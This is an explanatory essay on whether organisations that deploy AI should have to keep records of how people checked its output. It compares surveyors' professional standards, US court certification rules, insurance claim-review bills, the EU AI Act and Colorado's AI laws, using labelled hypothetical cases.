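# Should organisations that deploy AI have to record how they checked its output?

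## What a duty to record checks on AI output would mean

Many organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft documents and recommend decisions, and many of the rules on such use require a person to check the output before anyone acts on it. A duty to record those checks would also require the organisation to write down, at the time, what the person looked at, how they tested it and what they concluded. The organisation would break the rule if that record was missing or false, even if the output was right and nobody was harmed. Chartered surveyors have worked under such a duty since 9 March 2026, when Pullinger and Rowlands's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025) took effect as a standard of their professional body, the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors. People disagree about whether every organisation that uses AI should have a similar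 duty.

### Deployers, verification and diligence records

The duty would fall on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or decisions, rather than the developer that built it. The European Union's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a deployer as any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes, and calls the developer a "provider". One company can be both, such as an insurer that builds and runs its own claims software.

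Verification means the steps a person or organisation takes to find out whether an AI output is right before relying on it. Comparing the reason given in a draft letter with the patient's medical notes counts as verification, but polishing the letter's wording does not.

A diligence record is an account, written at the time, of who did a check, what they checked, how they checked it and what they concluded. Auditors have used a strict version for two decades. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets the test in *AS 1215*, its standard on audit documentation. The file must enable "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what procedures the auditors performed, when, how far they went and what they found, and to identify who did the work and who reviewed it. The file must also keep significant evidence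 that was inconsistent with the final conclusion. For AI, the test would be whether a competent stranger could reconstruct the check from the record alone.

A recorded-diligence duty is a legal or professional duty to make and keep records of how an organisation checked its AI's output. It differs from a duty to write an impact assessment, which studies a system's likely harms before or during its use. An insurer can have an excellent impact assessment of its claims software without knowing whether anyone checked a particular denial.

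### An invented insurer

Suppose a health insurer's AI system drafts 10,000 claim decisions a month, and 2% of them, or 200, contain an error that changes what the claimant receives. If a proper check takes six minutes, checking every draft takes 1,000 hours a month, roughly the work of six full-time reviewers. At $50 an hour, that costs $50,000 a month, or $5 a claim. If the reviewers caught every mistake, the insurer would spend $250 for each wrong decision it corrected.

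Reviewers would also need time to record their checks. Each minute they spend on this per claim adds about 167 hours a month across the 10,000 claims, or about $8,300. The insurer could save most of the money with a dip sample, a random selection of outputs that reviewers check in full to judge the quality of the rest, but errors outside the sample would still reach claimants.

The figures are made up, but the setting is ordinary. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the American health policy research organisation KFF, cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in 16 US states. Of the health insurers that responded, 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks that included deciding in advance whether to cover a treatment.

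### Four duties on one claim

Suppose one of the 200 wrong drafts denies a claim for a spinal scan on the grounds that the patient had not tried physiotherapy first. The policy requires six weeks of physiotherapy, and a letter in the file shows the patient completed eight. To prevent such denials, a legislature could hold the insurer responsible for the result, or require it to check the draft, attest to the check or record the check. American lawmakers and regulators have written versions of all four rules.

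An outcome duty makes the insurer answer for the result, however it was reached. If the denial is wrong, the insurer must pay the claim and perhaps a penalty. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate, starts from this principle in its template for state guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2023), under which decisions that AI makes or supports must comply with the same insurance laws as any others. The template also requires insurers to adopt policies and controls for their AI, so it is not purely an outcome duty. At least 25 states had issued guidance on this model by early April 2026, according to KFF. An outcome duty depends on somebody discovering the mistake, and a patient who believes the denial letter and goes without the scan will not challenge the decision.

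A duty to check applies earlier. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually before the insurer refuses a claim on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source", which is broad enough to include an AI system. In the scan case, a director who did this properly would find the letter. But the act itself does not require the director to give an account of the steps, so a breach is hard to prove unless it is crude. A director who opens every file but approves every draft unread is much harder to catch than the large claims administrator in a case KFF describes. The US Department of Labor alleged that the administrator had denied claims in bulk without evaluating medical need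 individually, using an automated process that may not have involved AI. The case ended in a settlement and a compensation fund.

Lawmakers can also require an attestation, a signed statement that someone did the check, without requiring an account of the steps. The Arizona Legislature (2025) summarised an existing state rule that a medical director who refuses to authorise a treatment in advance must sign a written denial explaining the refusal. The explanation covers the reason for the decision but not how the director tested it. The Florida Senate's *SB 794* (2025), which failed, would have required a qualified person to review, approve and sign off on every denied claim. A signature links a named person to the decision, and an employer or a regulator can punish someone for falsely signing that a check took place. But signing takes only a second or two, and the signature looks the same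 whether or not the signer read the file.

Auditors have long dealt with this confusion. Goldman, Landes and Mayes list it among the misconceptions that reviewers found when they inspected other firms' audits. One auditor of a pension plan had signed off the step for testing whether participants were eligible and believed that this was enough documentation, although the file had no record of the evidence. When the PCAOB adopted its standard, *AS 1215* (2004), it wrote in the appendix that a signed-off list of steps should generally not be the only proof that an auditor did the work.

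The fourth option is to require the record itself. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) came close to this and combined three of the duties. Before denying a claim that AI had helped to process, a qualified person would have had to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI and review the accuracy of its output. The insurer would have had to keep detailed records of those actions, including who decided, when and on what basis. The denial letter would have had to state that AI was not the sole basis for the decision. WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, reported that groups representing hospitals and doctors supported the bill and insurance-industry groups opposed it. The House passed it 108 to 0 on 5 March 2026, but according to the Florida Senate's history of *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026), it died in the Senate's Rules Committee eight days later.

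An organisation can meet some of the four duties and breach others when the check was good but the result was bad, or the reverse. In each row below, the reviewer has signed the denial of the scan.

| What happened | Answer for the result | Do the check | Attest to the check | Record the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic never sent the letter. The reviewer checks carefully and writes an honest account. The denial is wrong. | Breach | No breach | No breach | No breach |
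| The reviewer never opens the file and writes nothing. The denial happens to be right. | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| The reviewer checks carefully and writes nothing. The denial is right. | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach |

The last row is the contentious one. A recorded-diligence duty penalises an insurer that did good work and got a good result but kept no record of the work. The PCAOB accepts that consequence for auditors and treats a failure to document as a violation in its own right. Its reason applies equally to insurance claims. An inspector who finds only a signature a year later cannot tell whether the reviewer checked the file carefully or never opened it.

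### Why a system log is not a diligence record

Many AI systems keep a system log, an automatic record of inputs, outputs and user actions, but this does not by itself solve the problem of recording how the output was checked. *Article 26* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. McClune (2026) writes in an opinion column, *AI’s human in the loop means you*, that most global companies will have to comply by December 2027.

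For the scan claim, a log might show that the reviewer opened the file at 9.14, opened the clinical notes a minute later and approved the denial at 9.20. The reviewer could have spent those six minutes checking the claim properly, or just as easily on a phone call. The log would not show whether they saw the physiotherapy letter or, if they did, why they thought it did not count. In a diligence record for the same claim, the reviewer would write that the draft relied on a lack of physiotherapy, that the letter showed eight weeks of it when the policy requires six, and that they therefore approved the scan. Another specialist could check that reasoning against the letter.

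The Florida bill requires the record to include the reviewer's name, title and identifier, the time of the decision, and the "basis" for the denial. Software can fill in all of these except the basis without any effort from the reviewer. Somebody has to state the basis, but a reviewer could paste in the reason that the AI gave, and the entry would look complete.

Logs have the advantage that the person under scrutiny does not write them. If the log shows that a file was open for eight seconds, a note describing a thorough reading of it is probably false. A log can therefore help to test a diligence record, but neither a log nor a description of who is responsible for what can replace one. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticises companies for offering an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, when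 the evidence should include a named reviewer, that person's authority and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

### How the duty could make AI use safer

A duty to record checks on AI output reduces harm only if it prompts organisations to check, the checks find errors, the records describe the checks that took place, someone reads the records, and bad records have consequences. Each dispute about the duty concerns one of these five conditions.

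At the invented insurer, the rule only adds some writing for a reviewer who already reads every file. It is aimed at the reviewer who approves drafts without reading them. That reviewer cannot honestly complete the form without opening the file, but may write something plausible instead of opening it. Staffing also matters, because if the insurer employs two reviewers where a full check needs six, each claim gets about two minutes, whatever the form requires.

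Reviewers may check AI output and still miss many errors. People who work with machines are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. If the insurer's reviewers catch only half of the 200 errors, 100 wrong decisions still go out and each correction costs $500 instead of $250. Truthful records would not show the missed errors, since reviewers can't record what they didn't notice. The insurer could measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real drafts.

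The third link fails when the reviewer's account doesn't match the work done. Reviewers under time pressure can copy an old note or have an AI system write one. McClune cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers from OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Those contractors were not writing diligence records, but a claims reviewer with a hundred files to clear would face much the same temptation.

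The records would also need readers. For an audit file, the PCAOB mentions supervisors, quality reviewers, inspection teams, successor auditors and newcomers who need to understand last year's work. The insurer would produce 120,000 records a year, and it is less clear who would read them. The Florida bill gave state regulators the power to examine insurers' compliance, but they might not use it.

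People can disagree about what should follow from a missing record, as they did over the PCAOB's rules for auditors. The PCAOB first proposed a rebuttable presumption, taken from California law, under which undocumented work would be treated as not done unless the auditor produced evidence that it was. Commenters objected that this might affect court cases, and the PCAOB dropped the phrase. It still required auditors with gaps in their files to produce other persuasive evidence of the work, and an oral explanation alone is not enough.

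The links act at different times. Once a reviewer checks the scan claim and finds the letter, the patient gets the scan, even if nobody reads the note. Reading and consequences matter later, because they give reviewers a reason to keep checking after the novelty has gone and help managers notice that the AI keeps overlooking physiotherapy letters. A duty with strong early links and weak later ones might therefore work for a few months and then become less effective.

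Supporters believe the duty would work well enough because people check more carefully when they must write down how they did it, and the records expose those who did not check. Sceptics expect symbolic compliance, in which organisations keep the required records but check no better than before. Others would instead let deployers choose how to check, hold them liable for wrong decisions, and give the people affected strong rights to challenge those decisions.

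## Professional rules that require a record of how AI output was checked

Surveyors and American lawyers both work under new rules on checking AI output. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) requires its members to write down their reasons for trusting an output, while American courts have tended to require only a check and a lawyer's signature.

### What a surveying firm must write before it uses AI

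The RICS standard applies worldwide to individual members and to firms that RICS regulates. RICS takes it into account in disciplinary cases, and Pullinger and Rowlands think judges will probably do the same in disputes over a surveyor's work.

Most of the duties apply only when AI output has a "material impact" on a surveying service. A firm decides this by considering whether the output could influence the service and, if so, what kind of influence it has in the circumstances. A summary of documents counts if the surveyor relies on it when writing a report. A draft of all or much of a professional opinion also counts, as does a recommendation about which part of a building to inspect for a fault. Output that only organises the surveyor's diary presumably would not count.

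A firm has to record a decision that its use of AI is material, and the reasoning behind it, but not a decision that it is immaterial. A firm that wrongly treats its lease summaries as immaterial may therefore have nothing on file about them except a general AI policy, and an inspector who relied on the paperwork would not know to look for them.

Before using a system that will have a material impact, the firm must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool. It has to consider the services it offers, the nature of the task and the other tools that could do it. It also has to weigh the risks to data, the likelihood and consequences of errors and bias, and whatever information it can get about effects on the environment and the people concerned. The firm can use a standing written policy instead of repeating the assessment for every client, as long as the policy covers each service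 and gives reasons.

The firm must also keep a register of these AI systems, showing what each one is for, when the firm first used it and when the firm will next review whether it is still suitable. A second register must cover, at a minimum, the risks of bias, wrong output, gaps in what the firm knows about the system and its training data, and what happens to the data the firm puts in. For each risk, the firm records how likely and how serious it is, how the firm plans to manage it, how much of it the firm will accept, and a rating such as red, amber or green. The staff who make decisions about the firm's AI must update the risk register at least once a quarter.

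Before a firm buys a system, it must send the supplier written questions about the system's environmental impact, who took part in developing it, compliance with data and confidentiality law, permissions to use people's data, the quality and diversity of the training data, and the supplier's liability. If the supplier gives little or no information, the firm must record the resulting risks, but it can apparently still go ahead.

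Surprisingly, the list of questions does not include how often the system gets things wrong. The firm must record how far anyone has tested the system for its purpose, but a note that nobody had tested it would seem to satisfy that requirement.

All these documents describe systems, and a firm could complete them all without anyone checking a lease summary against the lease. In that respect they are closer to impact assessments than to diligence records. They could still prevent harm by helping a firm avoid bad software.

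### Two reliability decisions about one lease

The standard also requires the surveyor to decide whether an individual output with a material impact is reliable, and to put that decision in writing. The surveyor must use professional judgement, including a sceptical attitude to evidence, to make the decision. A junior colleague can draft the written decision, but an appropriately qualified surveyor must supervise the work and accept responsibility by name for using the output.

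Suppose a surveyor is valuing a small office building as of 1 January 2027 and wants an AI system to summarise the tenant's lease. If the lease is confidential, the firm needs written consent from the people affected before uploading it, and must take reasonable steps to satisfy itself that the upload is not too risky. The summary describes a 15-year lease that began on 1 January 2020, at £80,000 a year, with no right for the tenant to leave early. If that is right, the tenant must pay rent for another eight years, a total of £640,000 before any increases.

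The summary is wrong. In 2023 the landlord and tenant signed a deed amending the lease to allow the tenant to leave on 1 January 2030. Only three years of rent, or £240,000, is certain, so a buyer would probably pay less for the building.

The table shows two decisions that the surveyor might write. Each has an entry for everything the standard requires.

| Required content | Written after reading the lease | Written without opening it |
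|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | The uploaded file contains the lease and every later amendment. | The uploaded file is complete. |
| Concerns about reliability | The summary gives no early exit for the tenant and does not mention the 2023 deed. | AI summaries can leave out important terms. |
| Reason for each concern | The deed is a faint scan at the very end of the file. | AI systems are known to make such mistakes. |
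| Whether anything could lessen the concern | Yes, comparing the summary with the lease and the deed. The surveyor read both in full and found that the tenant can leave on 1 January 2030. | Yes, a surveyor could compare the summary with the lease. |
| Effect on reliability, and conclusion | The summary is wrong about the early exit but right about the term and rent. It is usable with that correction. | The concern is minor. The summary can reasonably be used for the valuation. |
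| Surveyor responsible | Named | Named |

The surveyor who wrote the right-hand version has broken the standard, because nobody exercised much judgement, but a regulator would struggle to prove it from the document. The standard requires the surveyor to write whether anything *could* be done about each concern, which this surveyor did truthfully, but does not expressly require the surveyor to write what they did. The most useful sentence in the table is the one in the left-hand version about reading both documents in full, which the surveyor included voluntarily.

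The American auditing standard AS 1215 is stricter than the RICS rule for surveyors, because it requires auditors' files to show what procedures they performed. RICS focuses on the surveyor's concerns about the output and whether it is good enough despite them. A diligence record is an account of who checked what, how, and with what conclusion. The surveyors' duty is strong on who checked and what they concluded, but weak on how they checked.

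The duty may still do some good, because specific concerns are hard to invent. A surveyor is unlikely to write that the 2023 deed is a faint scan at the end of the file without having looked at the file. RICS could therefore treat concerns that would fit any AI summary as inadequate. Even a generic concern has some value as evidence if the client later loses money, because the file will contain a named surveyor's admission that the summary could have been compared with the lease, and no record that anyone compared them.

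Before using AI with a material impact, firms must also tell clients in writing when and why they will use it. If a client asks, the firm must be able to explain in writing its decisions on the reliability of the AI's output. A client who knows the building might notice at once that the decision overlooks the deed.

Under the procedure, surveyors who conclude that an output is not fit for its purpose must write to the client with their reasoning or a summary of it, but those who conclude that it is fit need to contact the client about it only if asked. This could give a busy surveyor a small reason to prefer the favourable answer, or to quietly correct the output before reaching any formal conclusion. Quiet correction would do the client no harm, but the firm could come to think its AI performs better than it does.

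### What changes when the AI produces thousands of outputs

When a firm uses AI to produce many outputs, such as valuations of thousands of houses for a mortgage lender, RICS accepts that it is generally unnecessary and disproportionate for surveyors to examine each one and write a reliability decision about it. They must instead take random dip samples at regular intervals. The firm remains accountable for every output, including those nobody examined.

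RICS sets no sample size and no error rate at which a firm should stop using the system, and "regular" could mean weekly or yearly. The passage on dip samples also doesn't expressly require the firm to record the results in writing. A firm that produces a lot of AI output can therefore end up with less paperwork per output than one that produces little.

This matters if the surveyors' approach is to be extended to every deployer. The invented health insurer, with 10,000 AI-drafted decisions a month, would almost certainly qualify as a high-volume user. If it checked a random 200 at six minutes each, the work would take 20 hours a month instead of 1,000. On average, the sample would contain four of the month's 200 wrong drafts. Even if the reviewers caught all four, the other 196 would go out unless the sample led the insurer to find and correct them.

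The patient who needs the spinal scan would have a one in fifty chance of being in the sample. The patient's best hope would be that a reviewer had noticed in an earlier month that the AI was overlooking physiotherapy letters, and that the insurer had fixed the problem. So for large deployers, a duty modelled on the surveyors' standard would mostly be a duty to take samples, and its usefulness would depend largely on whether they acted on the results.

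Sampling is less suitable when a single error could do grave and irreversible harm. The RICS standard makes no explicit exception for such cases, though its general requirement of professional judgement may lead a sensible surveyor to check them individually. A rule for hospitals or insurers would probably have to address such cases explicitly.

### Rules for American lawyers

Courts are dealing with the narrower problem of lawyers filing documents that contain court decisions, or quotations from real decisions, that generative AI invented. A lawyer can discover an invented case by looking it up, but courts disagree about whether they need a new rule requiring lawyers to do so.

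The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) created Part 161, a policy that has allowed lawyers to use AI in preparing court papers since 1 June 2026. The policy advises against requiring lawyers to disclose that use, on the grounds that their existing duties already cover everything they submit, however they wrote it. The court system's advisory committee had argued that the promise implicit in a lawyer's signature was the best protection against invented material, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026).

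Individual New York courts can go a little further by adopting a model rule attached to the policy. Under that rule, lawyers who use AI must carefully review the paper and independently make sure that it contains no fabricated material. By signing the paper, they certify that they did the review and that the paper contains none. The rule is optional, but a notice from the New York State Bar Association describes its review requirement as part of the statewide rule.

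Other courts require the check itself. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires the person responsible for a document to verify any part that AI produced or modified. Connecticut's state judges require lawyers, and people representing themselves, to independently verify all citations, legal authorities and evidence from generative AI. Those who do not may lose their case over it, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

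On 20 November 2026 the 10th Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, approved a certification rule for lawyers and people representing themselves. From 1 January 2027, they will have to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite, according to Henderson (2026) in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. They must make sure that each source exists, that the quotations and references are accurate, and that the decisions they cite support their argument, the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ reports in *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026). The last check is the most demanding because it can require reading the whole decision, whereas confirming that a case exists takes seconds.

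The court will be able to penalise breaches by striking out a document, refusing to consider an argument or dismissing the appeal. It may also fine people, make them pay some of the other side's legal fees and start disciplinary proceedings against lawyers. РАПСИ reports that the court can punish the lawyer who signed, the client or both.

The 10th Circuit in Denver is the first federal appeals court to adopt such a rule, but the 5th Circuit in New Orleans tried earlier. Its proposal would have made lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked all the text it produced for accuracy and approved it (Strench, 2023). The court dropped the proposal in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were good enough. New York later accepted essentially the same argument. The 10th Circuit's proposal drew only a few comments, so it may have succeeded as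 much because it met little opposition as because the case for it was better.

Individual judges have written their own versions. In the federal court for Colorado, the *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires a certificate signed by everyone who helped to draft a filing. If they used AI, each of them must certify that a human personally reviewed the AI's language for accuracy, even if someone edited it later, and that the citations refer to real cases. The reviewer can be the person who filed the document or "another human", so a lawyer can sign for a check that a colleague did without naming the colleague. The order also includes examples of acceptable certificates, which lawyers could copy whether or not anyone did the check.

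Judge Vernon Broderick, a federal judge in New York, requires lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI and to certify that they independently reviewed the result and verified its accuracy. According to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, the rule was only five weeks old when Broderick applied it in a tax case in December 2025. He therefore told the parties to submit a short declaration identifying any documents they had prepared with generative AI since the rule took effect. Such disclosure gives a judge some idea of which filings to examine more closely, but it does not show how anyone checked them.

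Judge Olvera, a federal judge in southern Texas, comes closer to prescribing a method. Under the judge's rule, quoted in Yeary (2026), parties must certify at the start of a case either that they will not use generative AI to draft filings or that a person will check its language "using print reporters or traditional legal databases". Print reporters are bound volumes of court decisions. The rule excludes one bad method, checking with another chatbot. But the lawyers sign before anyone has written the filings, so the certificate is a promise to check them and cannot be evidence that anyone did.

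The New York courts have given the clearest advice to keep a record. In a guide issued on 26 October 2026, they recommend that lawyers independently verify every fact, quotation and claim from AI, compare its output with established legal databases and look for hidden bias. They also recommend that lawyers keep a written record of the verification, as 何 (2026) reports in *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」*, an article in the Taiwanese press. This fits with the courts' decision not to require disclosure, because the lawyer keeps the record privately and the judge has no routine reason to see it.

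Such a record could protect a lawyer whose filing contains a mistake. If the file shows that someone looked up all 30 cases and misread one, a judge will probably be more lenient than if it contains only an assurance that everyone was careful. Companies outside the legal profession now have a similar incentive. A US Justice Department memorandum of 3 December 2026 tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of how people used its AI, although it creates no new duty, according to *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026).

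Most of these rules bind the person who signs the document, but contain little about the firm that bought the AI system and decided how much time its lawyers would have to check the output. Bar associations can also address the firm. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, cover verification alongside a lawyer's duty of diligence and have a separate guideline on the responsibilities of firms and managers. The surveyors' standard covers both the firm and the individual. A duty on deployers would also need to cover both, because a reviewer given two minutes to check each claim cannot add staff.

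### How many of the rules require more than a signature

The table groups the rules by the most demanding written record or action each requires. It counts New York's model rule separately from the statewide policy because courts can choose whether to adopt the model rule.

| Main requirement | Rules |
|---|---|
| Answer for the contents under existing duties | New York's Part 161 |
| Check the AI's output | Oklahoma's criminal appeals court; Connecticut's state courts |
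| Attest to the check | 10th Circuit; Colorado standing order; Judge Broderick; Judge Olvera; New York's model rule |
| Write down reasons for relying on the output | RICS |

Five of the nine rules rely on an attestation, and only the surveyors' standard requires written reasoning about an individual output. None expressly requires a list of the steps taken to check an output. The New York courts' guide recommends a written record of verification but does not require one. American judges can set requirements for their own courtrooms, as Broderick and Olvera did, so stricter rules may exist elsewhere.

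The courts have a good reason to ask for less paperwork than RICS does. In a contested case, opposing lawyers want to find mistakes and can look up every citation. They will probably find an invented case whether or not anyone kept notes, and the judge can then punish the lawyer who signed the filing. This protection is weaker for subtler errors, such as citing a real decision that does not quite support the argument, and it may fail when the other side has no lawyer.

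Surveyors' clients are in a weaker position. A buyer who relies on the valuation of the office building may not learn about the 2023 deed until the tenant moves out in 2030. By then the surveyor may have forgotten the job or left the firm, and the file may be the only evidence of what anyone checked. The health insurer's patients are worse off still, because many will never learn that their denial was a mistake. If other deployers' errors are equally hard to discover, a signature like those courts accept will protect people less than it does in court.

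## What AI laws require deployers to record

General AI laws cover far more organisations than the surveyors' standard does, but they mostly require logs, assessments and notices from deployers. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 expressly requires ordinary deployers to record how someone checked a particular output. Colorado's rules come closer because they give deployers a reason to keep that evidence.

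### The European Union's AI Act

Most of a deployer's duties under the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and AI used for purposes listed in an annex, such as filtering job applications or judging whether someone is creditworthy.

Suppose a warehouse company uses AI to score 200 applicants for a supervisor's job that requires two years' experience. One applicant has three years' experience with two employers, but the system misses the second employer and counts only one year. The applicant gets a low score and the company rejects them.

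The European Commission's text of Article 26 requires the company to follow the developer's instructions for using the system. The company must assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system works, tell applicants that it is using the system on them, and keep the system's logs. If the company has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must stop using the system and inform the developer and the regulator.

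The company could do all this without anyone comparing a low score with the CV behind it. Article 26 lets deployers decide how to organise their staff to carry out the oversight measures that the developer specifies. A developer could state in its instructions that deployers must check a sample of scores and record the results, and deployers would then have to do so. But a developer has little commercial reason to make its product more work to use than a competitor's.

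Deployers may struggle to produce even the logs when asked. According to the IAPP article on gaps in deployers' evidence, most mid-sized companies have data retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

Article 27 also requires a narrower group to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. In the version adopted in 2024, this group includes only public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. The warehouse company would not have to complete this assessment. A public hospital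 recruiting a porter would, but it would finish the assessment before it received any applications.

The Act comes closest to requiring a record of how output was checked in its rules on identifying people from their faces or other physical features. When police use AI to identify someone from recorded footage, Article 26 requires them to document each use in the case file. For remote identification more generally, Article 14 of the 2024 text requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those two people, but not to record how they verified the match.

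European regulators have never enforced the high-risk duties, because none applies yet. Deployers who use AI for the purposes in the annex, such as hiring, were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved that date to 2 December 2027. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* keeps the same approach to oversight, and still begins with the duties to follow instructions and assign competent people.

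### Colorado's 2024 act and its repeal

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, Senate Bill 24-205. It aimed to prevent unlawful discrimination that results from the use of AI. Deployers would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination, run a risk-management programme and assess the impact of their systems every year. The act also offered legal protection to firms that followed a recognised framework. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, names two, the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the international standard ISO 42001.

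The act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, and the AI company xAI challenged it in court. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that the state would not enforce the act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law as focused on transparency and consumer rights.

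| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No new duty, but existing discrimination law still applies |
| Risk-management programme | Required | Not required |
| Impact assessment | Every year | Not required |
| Following a recognised framework | Gives legal protection | No equivalent |
| Records to keep for three years | Impact assessments | Records reasonably necessary to show compliance |
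| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |

Businesses had complained that the risk-management and impact-assessment duties were too broad, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Polis had signed the 2024 act with misgivings about its effect on the industry, and later set up a working group to redraft it. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* compares the group's draft to state privacy laws, which rely mainly on disclosure, and the 2024 act to the EU's approach. A supporter of the change could argue that a notice and a review of the decision help a rejected applicant more than an assessment in the company's files.

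The argument for the older approach is that some harms are visible only across many decisions. If the warehouse company's software regularly undercounts the experience of people who have had several employers, each applicant sees only their own rejection. An assessment that compared scores with CVs could find the pattern, and the company could fix the software before the next round of hiring.

The 2024 act did not require deployers to record how they checked AI output either, so its repeal does not show that lawmakers rejected such records. The act required impact assessments of the AI systems themselves, much as New York City's hiring-algorithm law requires yearly bias audits.

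### Records under the 2026 act

The new act covers AI that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. An output materially influences a decision only if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

The warehouse company must give notice that it uses such a system. Within 30 days of rejecting the applicant, it must explain in plain language what part the AI played and how to ask for more information. The applicant can then ask how to correct wrong personal data, and can request "meaningful human review" of the decision.

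The company must keep "records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after each decision. The act's examples are identifiers for the version of the software, lists of changes to it, and documentation of changes that reduce risk. All of these describe the system. But the company also has to be able to show that any human review was meaningful, and the act's definition of that is fairly demanding. The reviewer must:

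- have the authority to change the decision;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- have enough information to understand what the system is for, its limits and the main factors behind the output;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- not "default to the system output".

The company would probably struggle to demonstrate the last two without some account of what the reviewer read and why they agreed or disagreed with the score. That account would be close to a diligence record, but the company would need it only if the applicant asked for a review. The act does not require anyone to check the original score.

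Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a breach before suing, if it can be fixed, unless the breach was knowing or repeated. A company can send a late notice within 60 days, but it cannot honestly create a record of a human check that someone should have written months earlier. The attorney general could treat the missing record as impossible to fix, or accept a fresh review and a promise to keep better notes. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first financial year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time employee.

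The act would do almost nothing for the patient whose insurer wrongly refused a spinal scan. It treats insurers as compliant in their insurance business if they are subject to an existing Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. It also exempts health insurers and other organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from most of its duties, except in employment decisions. The act would therefore require the invented insurer to explain an AI-influenced rejection to someone who applied to be a claims reviewer, but not an AI-influenced denial to a patient.

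### The presumption that a score mattered

Companies often say that AI only advises and a person decides. Whether Colorado's act applies to them depends on how much the advice mattered, which an outsider can rarely find out. The state therefore presumes that the AI's output influenced the decision and lets the company produce evidence that it did not.

The first draft of the rules, published on 11 August 2026, offered two standards for deciding when an output counts as more than trivial. Both came with a rebuttable presumption, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the evidence that could rebut the presumption included a judgement that the decision-maker had recorded before the output was available. For example, if a recruiter rates a CV at 10 a.m. and the AI's score arrives at 11 a.m., the score cannot have shaped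 the rating.

The department chose between the standards in an interim draft on 6 October. Under that draft, the state would presume influence if the output was about the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. A company could answer with evidence from the time of the decision, such as evidence that the decision-maker had independently reviewed substantial other information, or that the company had applied fixed cut-offs consistently. Consistent cut-offs would not, however, help an applicant whose experience the system had miscounted.

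Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected that the draft confused correlation with causation. Crenshaw argued that a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate system would trigger the presumption every time, so the rule would penalise accuracy and weaken the incentive to have a person review the output. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, had asked in July for nearly the opposite presumption. It wanted the act to exclude general-purpose AI tools whenever a person kept full authority over the decision, even if that person referred to the output.

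Crenshaw is right that agreement alone proves little. But the company knows what its recruiter did, and neither the applicant nor the attorney general does. If the state had to prove influence, a company would have a good reason to keep no notes. A company that fails to rebut the presumption also owes the applicant only an explanation and a possible review, and has not been found to have discriminated.

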